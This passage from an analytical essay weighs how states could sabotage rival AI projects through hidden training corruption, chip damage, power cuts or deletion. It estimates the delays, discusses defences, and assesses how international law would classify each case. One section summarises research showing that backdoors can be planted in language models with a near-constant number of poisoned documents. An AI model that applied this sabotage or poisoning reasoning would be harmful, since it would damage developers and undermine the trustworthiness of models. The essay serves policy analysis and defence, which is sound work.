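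Much of the disagreement is about what Iran would have achieved without Stuxnet. Its output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed higher afterwards. But output was still far below what the centrifuges' designers had intended, so Stuxnet may have reduced it. Nobody can tell how much of the shortfall was due to Stuxnet and how much to the fragility of the centrifuges themselves.

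A rough calculation supports the lower estimates. The 1,000 centrifuges were about 12% of those installed. If all the machines were equally productive and Iran took six months to replace the broken ones, it lost about three weeks' output. This leaves out the time Iran spent on shutdowns and investigation, and any delay from scarce materials. CBS News reported that Iran probably had only a limited supply of some of the metals it needed for new centrifuges. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a delay of two or three years. Hayden's estimate may include effects the inspectors couldn't see, or it may reflect a wish to see the operation as a success, since he ran the CIA while American agencies were preparing it.

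Slayton also estimates that Stuxnet cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran. Most of the expense was for gathering intelligence. To make centrifuges fail in a particular way, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers ran them, and much of that knowledge was not on any computer. She adds that both sides cared so much about the nuclear programme that the cost hardly mattered to them. A government that feared a rival's AI as much might also pay a high price to delay it by a few weeks.

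Lindsay concludes instead that cyber operations slightly increase the power strong states already have over weak ones. American and Israeli hackers and spies were much more capable than Iran's defenders. Neither the United States nor China would have such an advantage over the other.

### North Korean missiles and the fast16 malware

In 2017, the New York Times reported that Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. Several launches failed in the following years, but that is weak evidence that the attacks worked, because new missiles often fail and outsiders couldn't examine the wreckage. The campaign may have slowed the programme or had little effect, and North Korea still tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017.

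A closer parallel to sabotaging AI became public only in April 2026. *fast16* (2026), by SentinelLABS, a security company's research arm, describes a malicious program from 2005 that altered the results of engineering calculations. Repeating a calculation on a separate, clean system could have exposed the errors. But the program spread through the victim's network, so another computer in the same building would probably have given the same wrong answer.

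Symantec's *Fast16*, a follow-up by another security company, identified the likely target. The program tampered with simulations of high explosives compressing uranium, as they do in a nuclear weapon, and left other simulations alone. It worked on up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers kept it up to date for years. They seem to have added support for one old version after a newer one. Symantec tentatively suggests that the victims noticed strange results and went back to older software, and that the attackers then adapted the program to it.

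Symantec thinks fast16 probably delayed work on a nuclear weapon but doesn't estimate for how long, and it is unclear how the victims reacted. The security expert Bruce Schneier judges in *Fast16 Malware* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the program was probably American and that its target was Iran. One clue is a leaked list that told operators at the US National Security Agency to ignore fast16 if they came across it, but this doesn't prove who wrote the program.

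Fast16 resembles an attack on AI training more than Stuxnet does, because it corrupted computation without breaking machines. It also stayed hidden longer. Someone uploaded part of it to a public malware database nearly ten years before SentinelLABS explained it, and almost no antivirus product flagged the file.

### Making the victim doubt itself

Hidden sabotage can cause further delay by discouraging the victim. When the Iranians couldn't explain why so many centrifuges were failing, they fired scientists and temporarily shut down large blocks of machines. Vićić and colleagues modeled this effect mathematically and found that it can help persuade a government to abandon a project, provided that doing so would also relieve the government of some other burden, such as sanctions.

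The effect weakens once the victim expects sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks its project has a 60% chance of being sound. Then an important test fails. If such a test fails 20% of the time in a sound project and 80% of the time in an unsound one, the government's confidence should fall to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 27%

and it may well give up. But if it thinks there was an even chance of sabotage, and that sabotage always makes the test fail, its confidence should fall only to 50%. If it is certain of sabotage, the failure tells it nothing and its confidence stays at 60%.

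In the extreme case, according to Vićić and colleagues, the saboteur gains nothing but has to continue anyway, because a victim that blames its failures on sabotage would become overconfident if the sabotage stopped.

AI developers have good reason to expect sabotage, since Stuxnet is famous and analysts have discussed MAIM openly since 2025. American chip controls make AI development harder for China, but it isn't clear that China could escape them by giving up advanced AI. A few disappointing models are therefore unlikely to make either country abandon the field. But a company might drop a promising method because of them, which could delay it more than the damaged training run did.

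### What each kind of attack would cost an AI developer

The main options have very different effects.

| Effect of the attack | What the developer loses | How soon it shows | How the developer recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training quietly gets worse | Work done since the damage began | After days or weeks, or only when the finished model disappoints | Return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the training |
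| Training data is corrupt | Whatever the model learned from it | Possibly never, if the damage is narrow | Clean the data and repeat the affected training |
| Chips fail early | Part of the cluster's computing power | Over weeks, perhaps looking like a bad batch | Replace the chips |
| Power or cooling stops | Work since the last checkpoint, plus time offline | Immediately | Restore the supply or replace ruined equipment |
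| Models disappear | Very little if separate copies survive, otherwise the whole run | Immediately, or when someone next needs the files | Restore a copy or train again |

Losing chips early in a training run slows it roughly in proportion to the share lost. If a tenth of the chips fail at the start of a 90-day run and nobody can replace them, the remaining chips need about 100 days to do the same work. A Chinese company would find replacements harder to get, so it might have to wait months for them or finish the run with fewer chips.

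Cutting the power may cause only a brief delay. A two-day blackout sets development back by two days, plus a little time to repeat lost work. An attack that ruined a large transformer or cooling system would cause a much longer delay, because suppliers can take many months to deliver a new one. But the damage would be physical and obvious, so the victim would find it harder to treat the attack as a minor incident.

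Deletion likewise causes either a substantial delay or almost none, depending on the victim's backups. The Beijing company whose engineer wiped its models and data presumably suffered so badly because it lacked good backups. A company with recent backups that can't be altered from its main network might be training again the next day. Even if it lost every copy, its engineers would still know how they had built the model, so they would have to repeat the computation but not the research, and they might do it faster the second time.

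### What the research on poisoned data shows

Attackers can "poison" a model by slipping harmful documents into the data it learns from, and they may need fewer of them than experts used to think. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch to test whether attackers need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. The smallest model had 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 6 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The largest had 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant, even though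 the largest model learned from about 43 times as much text. The percentage needed therefore fell as the training set grew. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples.

These experiments make poisoning look more practical, but they provide little evidence about how much it could delay a rival. They planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model meets a particular trigger. The model can work normally the rest of the time, so its developer may lose no time. Making the whole model less intelligent would require broader damage, which would probably take far more bad data and be easier to notice.

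The largest model in the study was also small compared with frontier models, and the researchers could put documents directly into the training data. A foreign agency would have to get its documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive later training. If the developer found a backdoor, however, the delay could exceed the time needed to remove it, because the developer might not trust the rest of its data until it had checked that too.

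### Counting the days

The delay from a corrupted training run is roughly the training that the developer has to repeat, plus the time it needs to diagnose and fix the problem. Suppose a run should take 90 days. An intruder starts corrupting it on day 30, the engineers notice on day 60, and they spend 10 days working out what happened before returning to the checkpoint from day 30. The 30 days of repeated training and 10 days of diagnosis mean the run finishes on day 130, 40 days late.

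The next table changes one part of the example at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Training repeated | Diagnosis and repair | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption from day 30, found on day 60 | 30 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| Found on day 35 | 5 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Found when the run ends on day 90 | 60 days | 10 days | 70 days |
| Found on day 60, but no checkpoint is trustworthy | 60 days | 10 days | 70 days |
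| Open deletion on day 60, with safe hourly checkpoints | Up to 1 hour | 2 days | About 2 days |

Most of the delay in these cases comes from secrecy. If the engineers had noticed the corruption after five days, the attack would have delayed them by 15 days, most of them spent on diagnosis. Open deletion delays them by only about two days.

But a saboteur who wants to stay hidden usually has to do less damage at a time. An attack that wastes 5% of a cluster's work and goes unnoticed for a year delays work by about 18 days. One that wastes half the work but lasts only two weeks causes a delay of seven days, plus the time needed for repairs. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen discusses, argues that cyber operations in general are limited by this kind of trade-off, in which an attacker who wants more speed, intensity or control usually has to give up some of the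 others.

The shift towards post-training changes how much delay an attack could cause. If a project consists of many shorter stages, ruining one stage causes less delay than ruining a single long run. But all the later stages may build on an early model. If damage to that model goes unnoticed, the developer may have to repeat several of those stages as well.

The developer might also release a weaker model without ever finding the corruption. The delay is then the time until the developer reaches the performance it would otherwise have had. If the next model is due in four months and is uncorrupted, the delay is about four months. It is longer if the intruder is still in the developer's systems when training of the next model begins.

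### From a delayed model to a change in the race

American models are currently seven or eight months ahead of Chinese ones, so if China delayed American AI by 40 days, it would still be about six months behind. China would need about six such operations to catch up, and the Americans would probably improve their security after discovering the first. If the United States did the same to China, its lead would grow to about nine months.

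Even these figures assume that delaying one company delays its country. The United States has several frontier developers. If the second-best is three weeks behind the best, an attack that delays the leader by 40 days sets the country back by only three weeks, because the second company takes the lead. China has even more companies that could take over. To delay either country by 40 days, an attacker would have to hit all its leading companies at about the same time or find a weakness they share, such as a common software supplier.

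Jason Healey, a critic of Maschmeyer whom Aanonsen also discusses, argues that cyber operations can hit many systems at once and that the effects of repeated operations can add up. He thinks governments have been cautious so far and might accept greater risks if more were at stake. These arguments are the best reason to expect larger delays than past cases suggest. A campaign against several AI companies could delay a country by months even if each operation delayed its target by only a few weeks.

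A short delay may also matter more if AI progress speeds up. If AI systems could do a year's worth of research in a month, a state that lost 40 days would fall behind by more than a year of research at the old pace. A delay that would matter little today could therefore decide which state gained an advantage later. But faster progress could also help the victim recover, if it still had AI systems to repair its software and improve its methods.

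### Is it as easy as *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests?

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents AI projects as easy targets for a capable state. Wildeford and Delaney are much more doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They argue that cyberattacks alone may not stop AI development because a developer could rebuild a damaged data centre or move training elsewhere. The developer could also spread training across many sites or put its computers in hardened, perhaps underground, facilities.

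According to a reply below their article defending the original paper, states can currently disrupt any large AI project severely, and an attempt to fully automate AI research would probably take months, long enough for a rival to notice and sabotage it.

Moving to another site is a good defence against a blackout but a weaker one against a hidden intruder. A company that copies its software and checkpoints to a new data centre may copy the intruder's malicious code too. The company also needs a spare cluster, and frontier training takes so many chips that few companies keep an equivalent one idle. They could take chips away from paying customers, which would limit the delay but lose them revenue. Spreading the work across many sites also protects less well against an intruder if all the sites run the same software.

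Hackers can get into a site that is hardened against physical attack. Natanz had no direct connection to the internet, and Albright and colleagues think Stuxnet would have needed to reach its control systems on a removable drive, perhaps carried in by an employee who didn't know it was infected. Isolating a frontier AI project would be harder because its engineers constantly change the code and bring in new data.

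Backups are probably the cheapest defence, though Wildeford and Delaney don't discuss them. They work very well against deletion, provided the attacker can't reach them too. They help less against gradual corruption, which a developer can look for by repeating parts of its training on a separate system and comparing the results. This check could have exposed fast16, but it uses chips that could otherwise train the next model.

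Still, the two sides are partly answering different questions. Wildeford and Delaney ask whether the threat of sabotage could deter a superpower, which requires an attack that is very likely to work. A government that only wants a few extra weeks can accept a lower chance of success. Sabotage could therefore be too unreliable for deterrence and still be worth attempting.

Getting into an AI company is probably easier than sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, and interviewees quoted by TIME in 2025 also thought the companies' security was poor. But a thief needs to copy the weights only once, while a saboteur has to understand the training process and alter it without the company's tests detecting the change, perhaps for weeks. Slayton points out that breaking into a network is relatively cheap but producing a precise physical effect is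 expensive.

AI training may be easier to study remotely than centrifuges were, because much of what an attacker would need to know is in code, logs and internal messages that a hacker can copy. An attack on AI could therefore take less human spying than Stuxnet did. But if a company changes its training software every week, an old plan would soon be useless. The programmers who wrote fast16 apparently had to adapt it to about ten versions of its target over several years, and a frontier AI developer might produce that many in a month or two.

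Finding an intruder could itself cause a long delay. The earlier example allowed 10 days for diagnosis, but the company might decide to check every computer and rebuild its network before it resumed training. If that took two months, the total delay would rise from 40 days to about 90. Tighter security might then slow its researchers for years. But the security work would also make the company harder to sabotage, so each further attack would cause less delay.

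### Will AI help the attacker or the defender?

AI should make sabotage campaigns cheaper to run, but it may also make them easier to detect. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects: attackers couldn't confidently predict what their operations would do, they had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and they had too few experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents, systems that can pursue goals with some independence, to help mainly with the shortage of experts.

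That shortage limits the delay a state could cause. One operation is unlikely to close a seven-month gap, and a campaign against many companies would need many skilled people to break into their systems and keep up with changes in their software. If AI agents could do much of this work, a government could run a campaign that it would previously have ruled out.

AI would help less with predicting what the sabotage would do. An attacker can test code on a copy of a common program, but it can't easily build a copy of a rival's frontier cluster and rehearse on it for three months. Without that rehearsal, the sabotage might do too little damage to matter, or so much that the engineers notice immediately.

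Most current evidence on AI hacking is about attack. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the best American models got most of the way through a simulated network, so AI can probably already do much of the work of breaking into an undefended system. The test doesn't show whether AI could corrupt a training run for a month without the engineers noticing, which would buy the most time.

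Defenders can use the same technology. Slayton argues that attack and defence need very similar skills, and that the defender has complete access to its own systems while the attacker has only a few ways in. An AI developer could have its models search its code for weaknesses and watch its training for anything unusual. SentinelLABS has turned its analysis of fast16 into a test of whether AI models can investigate such malware on their own. If they can do this reliably, someone might understand the next such program within days or weeks of its release, rather than after two decades.

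For now, AI probably helps attackers more with getting in and defenders more with limiting the damage. A company has to fix weaknesses in many products it didn't write, and some suppliers will be slow to respond. But it controls its own training and backups, and it can repeat suspicious work. If it uses AI to find corruption after five days instead of 30, the delay in the earlier example falls from 40 days to 15, even though the attacker got in just as easily.

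The balance between attack and defence may also differ between China and the United States. Chinese models are behind American ones in hacking, so a Chinese developer that relied on them for defence could face an American agency with better tools, while an American developer would have better tools than its Chinese attackers. That advantage would shrink if Chinese hackers stole an American model or gained access to one through an ordinary account.

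## Where does international law draw the line?

Most sabotage of AI projects would probably be unlawful under international law, but the victim would rarely be entitled to respond with armed force. How an operation delays a project matters more than how long the delay lasts. Hidden corruption that delays a developer by 40 days may break fewer rules than an attack that burns out a few thousand chips and delays the developer by a week.

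### Five levels of seriousness

Peacetime espionage is the mildest level. No general treaty bans it, although countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law. A breach of sovereignty, which is an intrusion on a state's authority over its own territory, is more serious. The third level is prohibited intervention, in which one state coerces another over something the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The fourth is the use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids. The most serious level is an armed attack, which permits the victim state to use force in self-defence.

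The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on these distinctions in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had laid mines in Nicaraguan waters and had armed, trained and paid the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that the mining, arming and training were uses of force, but that payment alone was only prohibited intervention. It also held that an armed attack differs from lesser uses of force in its "scale and effects", so a mere frontier incident would not qualify as one. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court added that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses, so a state can break them by hacking.

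The fullest attempt to apply these rules to hacking is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), the work of 19 legal experts. CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*, a web page from the NATO-linked research centre that led the project, says the manual represents only the experts' views, not those of NATO or any state. The experts used scale and effects to define force as well as armed attack. In their view, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. In doubtful cases they would consider, among other things, how severe the harm is, how directly it follows from the operation and whether the operation has a military character.

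A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is still in preparation. The CCDCOE launched it in 2021 as a five-year project and invited experts around the world to suggest changes in light of what states have done since. Two contributors wrote on the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025). Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, a profile of one of the general editors, described the project as ongoing in August 2026, and no finished text seems to have appeared by late November.

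Governments have made slower progress. A UN working group open to all member states discussed the subject from 2021 to 2025, and *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes the results. The members agreed that cyber operations too mild to count as force may still violate other principles, such as sovereignty or non-intervention. Brazil, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Finland wanted the final report to say when a cyber operation becomes a use of force, but Israel and Russia resisted. The members also failed to agree on self-defence, because Cuba, Russia and Syria objected to applying it automatically to cyber operations.

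### Does a break-in violate sovereignty?

The United Kingdom regards sovereignty as a principle that underlies other rules, not as a rule that a cyber operation can break by itself. It argues that any ban on state conduct must be clearly established in custom or treaty, and it finds no ban specific to cyber conduct beyond the one on intervention. On this view, a foreign agency that secretly spoils a British company's training run may have broken no international rule unless it also coerced the British state.

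France takes nearly the opposite view. In 2019 its Ministry of the Armies published a statement saying that a state that enters French systems without permission may already be breaching French sovereignty. Just Security's *France's Major Statement on International Law and Cyber* ranked the statement as the most significant by any state up to then.

Other governments accept the rule but say an operation breaks it only if it causes some harm, such as physical damage or an equivalent loss of function. Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) calls this "relative" sovereignty and lists Germany, New Zealand and the United States among its supporters. It puts France, Iran and Switzerland in the "pure" camp, which requires no harm.

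In January 2024, the African Union's 55 members joined the states that consider any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another's territory unlawful, however little harm it causes. In their statement, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, they also argue on political grounds that requiring a minimum level of harm would favour the most technically capable states, which could do a great deal without reaching it.

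The American position is less clear. The Defense Department's chief lawyer has endorsed the British view, according to the CCDCOE, but in 2021 the United States told the UN that a cyber operation could sometimes be unlawful even if it was neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention. This ambiguity lets the United States object to Chinese operations without ruling out its own.

China centres its legal position on sovereignty and submitted a paper on it to the UN in 2021. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) contrasts the strict national control that China and Russia favour with the Western preference for an open internet. China would therefore probably call any American intrusion into a Chinese data centre, even a harmless one, a violation of its sovereignty. The same principle would make China's own intrusions hard to defend.

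The European Union published a joint declaration on international law in cyberspace in 2024, but its members' national positions differ. France and Germany both treat sovereignty as a rule of international law, though only Germany requires a cyber operation to cause harm before it counts as a violation.

Wheatley (2023), in *Election hacking, the rule of sovereignty, and deductive reasoning*, notes that supporters of the sovereignty rule are said to prefer it to the ban on intervention because they don't have to prove coercion. The rule would have the same advantage in most cases of AI sabotage.

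### Can it be force if nothing breaks?

In 2012 the United States said that cyber activities would probably count as a use of force if they directly caused death, injury or significant destruction. The African Union likewise asks whether an operation is comparable to a conventional act of violence. But one of its examples is an operation that "permanently disables" critical infrastructure or civilian objects, which might be possible without physical damage.

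France goes further and does not rule out that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force, depending on factors such as who carried it out and what it targeted. In 2019 the Dutch government likewise did not rule out that an operation with very serious financial or economic effects could qualify. Neither position commits the government to calling a costly hack a use of force.

China has been more guarded. In 2019 it urged caution at the UN about applying the law on the use of force to cyberspace, and it appears not to have published its own test for when a cyber operation counts as force. Gronke and Steinbrecher list it among the states that want new binding rules, while the EU has argued that the existing law on state responsibility already applies. If an American operation wore out Chinese chips, Beijing could choose whether to call it a use of force.

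In *The Illusion of Sovereignty*, Andreichyn and Demediuk (2026) draw on Ukraine's experience of Russian attacks to criticise the whole comparison with physical strikes. They argue that it protects the aggressor, who can carry out many operations that each fall short of the threshold but together threaten a state's survival. A slow campaign against several AI developers would fit this pattern, but it would have to do far more harm than a few weeks' delay before anyone could plausibly claim that it threatened a country's survival.

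Lawyers have a similar disagreement about which cyber operations count as "attacks" under the law of armed conflict, and so come under its rules protecting civilians. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026) lists several proposed answers, including operations that cause injury or physical damage, those that force the victim to replace parts, those that merely disable a system and those that only corrupt data. The Tallinn experts agreed unanimously that operations causing injury or physical damage are attacks, and most counted having to replace parts as damage. This test applies only in an armed conflict, so it doesn't settle what counts as force in peacetime. But lawyers who disagree about one question would probably disagree about the other for much the same reasons.

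### Five cases

The table is a rough forecast of how lawyers would classify five operations against an AI developer. No court has ruled on anything like them.

| Operation | Breach of sovereignty? | Prohibited intervention? | Use of force? | Armed attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy copies the weights | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Training quietly gets worse | Disputed | Disputed | Very unlikely | No |
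| Chips physically wear out | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule | Disputed | Probably, if many fail | Unlikely, but disputed |
| A power cut also hits civilians | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule | Probably | Probably, if it causes deaths or serious damage | Possible, if many die |
| Models and backups disappear | Yes for most states that accept the rule | Disputed | Disputed | Unlikely |

Copying a model's weights is espionage. The Tallinn experts thought that peacetime cyber espionage was not unlawful in itself, though the way a state carries it out might be. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) rejects this and cites the African Union's position, under which copying data from servers in another country violates that country's sovereignty even if it causes no harm. *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026), an opinion piece in The National, also treats it as settled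 that data theft breaches sovereignty, but Britain would disagree. No published position seems to treat theft as a use of force, even if the weights were worth billions.

Quietly corrupting a training run is harder to classify because the computers keep working. The Tallinn experts couldn't agree whether an operation breaches sovereignty if it causes neither physical damage nor loss of function, though some would have included one that only changes how programs behave. The victim would argue that a cluster that spends a month producing a useless model has lost its function, and the attacker would reply that the chips ran their software correctly.

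The two lawyers would also disagree about coercion. The African Union defines coercion as a policy designed to restrain another state's will, and the policy doesn't have to succeed. An attempt to stop a country from acquiring advanced AI might therefore qualify. But a government that doesn't know about the sabotage feels no pressure to change its policy. Some lawyers would answer that taking away a state's ability to carry out a policy is also coercion, even if that state doesn't notice.

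Sabotage that wears out chips is the closest parallel to Stuxnet, which the Tallinn experts unanimously considered a use of force. They were split on whether it was also an armed attack, so The National goes beyond their consensus by placing Stuxnet in the top category. Destroying ten chips would hardly count as force, and most governments might not consider even the loss of thousands an armed attack. The United States, however, has long maintained that a state may defend itself against any unlawful use of force, not just the gravest. It would therefore have a legal argument for an armed response to damage that France, for example, might consider too slight to justify one.

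A power cut could be the most serious of the five because it can kill people who have nothing to do with AI. An hour's blackout that only stops a data centre is unlikely to count as a use of force. One that lasts for days in winter and shuts down hospitals probably does, and it could be an armed attack. In 2022 the British attorney general gave disruption of energy supplies as an example of prohibited intervention, so even Britain might find a breach of international law when nobody died. The saboteur might not have meant the blackout to spread beyond the data centre, and it is unsettled how far the ban on force depends on intention. Buchan (2026) examines that question for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*.

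Erasing models and backups would probably cause the sharpest disagreement about what counts as a use of force. The loss could be permanent and very expensive, yet the developer could start a new run on the same machines the next day. One issue is whether data is an object that an attacker can destroy. Schmitt (2024), the lawyer who directed the Tallinn Manual project, has compared states' positions on this in the law of armed conflict. Denmark says that data is generally not an object, while Costa Rica says that civilian data is one and deserves the same protection as any other civilian object. France protects "content data", which might include model weights. To argue that deletion is a use of force in peacetime, lawyers who followed Costa Rica could compare it to burning down a warehouse, while those who followed Denmark would have to rely on the economic harm.

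### Why it matters that the victim is a private company

A state's sovereignty covers private property on its territory, so the data centre's ownership makes little difference to France or the African Union, which don't require harm for a breach of sovereignty. Ownership matters more to those who do require harm. The Tallinn experts thought an operation could also breach sovereignty without causing damage if it interfered with an inherently governmental function, such as running elections or national defence. A company training a commercial chatbot performs no such function, but a state-run Chinese project or an American company training a model for the armed forces might.

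Coercion is also harder to prove. Companies normally decide how to train their own models, so the government would have to show that the saboteur was really acting against its national policy. An official plan to lead the world in AI would help its case. Economic loss raises a similar difficulty, because a loss that ruins one company may barely affect an economy as large as that of the United States.

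Only states can take countermeasures under international law. A company that hacked back on its own would probably be committing a crime, and if it hacked back on its government's orders, the government would be responsible. The main injured party may be the state where the sabotaged computers are located rather than the company's home state. If an American agency sabotages computers that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia, the agency has intruded on Malaysian territory.

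### Does the UN norm on critical infrastructure cover AI data centres?

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a set of voluntary, non-binding norms. Under one of them, states should not conduct cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public. Because the norm covers only activity that already violates international law, it doesn't help determine whether an operation is unlawful.

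The norm might cover an AI data centre, but the argument is weak for one that only trains models. Later UN reports left each state to decide which infrastructure it considers critical. The United States has no separate designation for the data centre industry, though a particular site might come under the broader category of information technology. Chinese authorities identify critical information infrastructure under their own rules. Either government could designate its leading AI sites at any time, but its rival might not accept that a model still in training provides any service to the public.

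The case for protecting a data centre is stronger if it already runs software for hospitals or banks, and the same is true of the power station that supplies it. Schmitt has proposed that states promise not to disrupt essential civilian functions or services, whatever type of infrastructure provides them. That promise would protect a hospital's software but not a training run in the next building.

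### When a hacker's act counts as a state's

To hold a state responsible, a victim has to link the hacker to that state in law as well as in fact. For the legal link, most governments look to articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, completed in 2001. The African Union accepts these articles as the applicable rules, while Russia and Iran say proper accountability needs a new treaty.

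Under the articles, anything an intelligence agency or army unit does in its official capacity counts as the state's act, even if the officers disobeyed orders. A private hacker's act counts if the hacker was following the state's instructions or acting under its direction or control. So if a foreign agency bribes an engineer to delete a company's models, the agency's government is responsible for the deletion. A state can also become responsible for a private person's act by later adopting it as its own.

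Money and general encouragement are not enough to make a state responsible for what a group does. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed and equipped the Contras, but the Court refused to hold it responsible for everything they did because it hadn't had "effective control" of the particular operations. A Chinese agency that gave hackers money and tools but let them choose their targets might escape responsibility for what they did to an American AI company. It would still be responsible for its own support, and the African Union points out that arming or training such groups can itself be a use of force.

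Using contractors complicates the question of US responsibility. Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026), in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*, report that a presidential memorandum ordered a programme to let private companies carry out offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. Suppose one of these companies attacked a Chinese AI developer instead. If the company was using governmental powers the programme had given it, the attack would be attributed to the United States even though the company had exceeded its authority. If it was an ordinary contractor that ignored its instructions, the United States would have a better case for denying responsibility.

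A state may also be at fault for failing to stop hackers on its territory who don't work for it. France, Japan and the African Union treat the duty to stop them as law, while Britain has treated it as a voluntary norm. The African Union says a government must take all feasible steps once it knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory to commit a wrong against another state.

Governments also disagree about evidence. Russia and Iran say nobody should accuse a state without technical proof, while Australia, Denmark and France say the law doesn't oblige a victim to publish it. A victim could still act without publishing its evidence, but it might persuade few other governments.

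### What the victim may do

At any level, the victim may retaliate in ways that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats, charging the hackers with crimes or tightening export controls. The victim doesn't have to prove a breach of international law to take these steps. The law permits stronger responses to more serious wrongs.

| What the saboteur has done | What the victim may do |
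|---|---|
| Espionage, if it breaks no other rule | Take unfriendly but lawful steps |
| Breached sovereignty or intervened unlawfully | Also demand reparation and take countermeasures |
| Used force short of an armed attack | The same, though the United States would also claim self-defence |
| Carried out an armed attack | Use necessary and proportionate force, alone or with allies |

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, not involving force, that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law or repair the harm. If a Chinese agency were corrupting an American company's training, the United States might disrupt the agency's servers until it stopped. The disruption would have to be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The United States would normally have to ask China to stop first, although Britain says a state need not always give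 notice, and the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow urgent action. The United States could not lawfully sabotage Chinese computers in Malaysia, because Malaysia had done nothing wrong.

A government that adopts the British view of sovereignty to keep its freedom to hack others also limits its own response to being hacked, because it cannot lawfully take countermeasures against an intrusion that breaks no rule. China has called discussion of countermeasures premature, and the African Union has reserved its position, so both might see an American countermeasure as another unlawful intrusion.

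A dispute between the United States and China over these rules might never be settled. Neither accepts the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, so the Court could hear the case only if both agreed or a treaty provided for it. Both can also veto action by the UN Security Council, as the United States did when a resolution called on it to comply with the Court's Nicaragua judgment.

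### The saboteur's defences

A state caught sabotaging a rival's AI development might claim self-defence because the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including the United States, Britain and Singapore, accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. The African Union calls this controversial and prefers a narrow reading of the Charter.

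Even the broader reading of self-defence requires that an attack be about to happen, and training an AI model is not an attack. The model might later help its owner attack someone, but so might a new factory or a better-educated army. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. A government that sabotaged an AI project because of what the finished system might do would have an even weaker claim, since a company building chatbots is further from a weapons programme than that reactor was. Its claim would be stronger if it had solid evidence that the rival was about to use AI in a disabling strike on the government's own nuclear forces. Even then, Article 51 would require it to report its action to the Security Council, which would mean giving up the operation's secrecy.

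Countermeasures are no easier to invoke. The rival must already have broken the law, and no general rule of international law forbids building powerful AI. China might cite American export controls, but states are largely free to choose what they sell, so at most it could allege a breach of a particular trade agreement. The United States might cite the theft or distillation of American models, but it would first have to show that the Chinese state was responsible and that the copying was an international wrong. Knowing what private companies were doing would not make China responsible for their acts, and the United States would struggle to show a wrong because its own lawyers have cast doubt on the sovereignty rule. A countermeasure must also aim to make the rival stop or repair a wrong, so sabotage meant simply to preserve a lead in AI would not qualify.

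A state can plead necessity even if its rival has done nothing wrong. It may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so doesn't seriously damage another state's essential interests. The plea would suit a government that feared its rival was about to lose control of a dangerous AI system. But necessity can't excuse a use of force, so the government could use it to justify stopping a training run but not wrecking the cooling system.

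In 1997 the Court ruled on a Danube dam project that Hungary had abandoned on environmental grounds. It accepted that a distant danger can be "imminent" if it is certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary hadn't proved such a danger and had other ways to respond. A government worried about superintelligence would have the same trouble, since experts disagree about whether the danger is real, let alone certain. It would also have to explain why it couldn't have warned its rival or negotiated. A state can't plead necessity if it helped to create the danger, which could rule out the plea for a government that had been racing to build the same technology.

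## Where do states draw the line in practice?

Governments tolerate much hacking they consider unlawful, and sometimes threaten serious consequences over hacking whose legal status is unclear. The limits they observe in practice come from what they do to one another, how the victims react and what they publicly warn each other not to do. Between the United States and China, these limits are fairly settled for spying but much less so for sabotaging an AI project, because no public case exists in which one country did this and the other had to respond.

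### Limits that both sides can recognise

Rivals can settle on a limit without discussing it if both see it as the obvious place to stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) describes asking people to choose heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they couldn't talk to. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. Heads is no better than tails, but people usually say it first, so each person expected the other to choose it.

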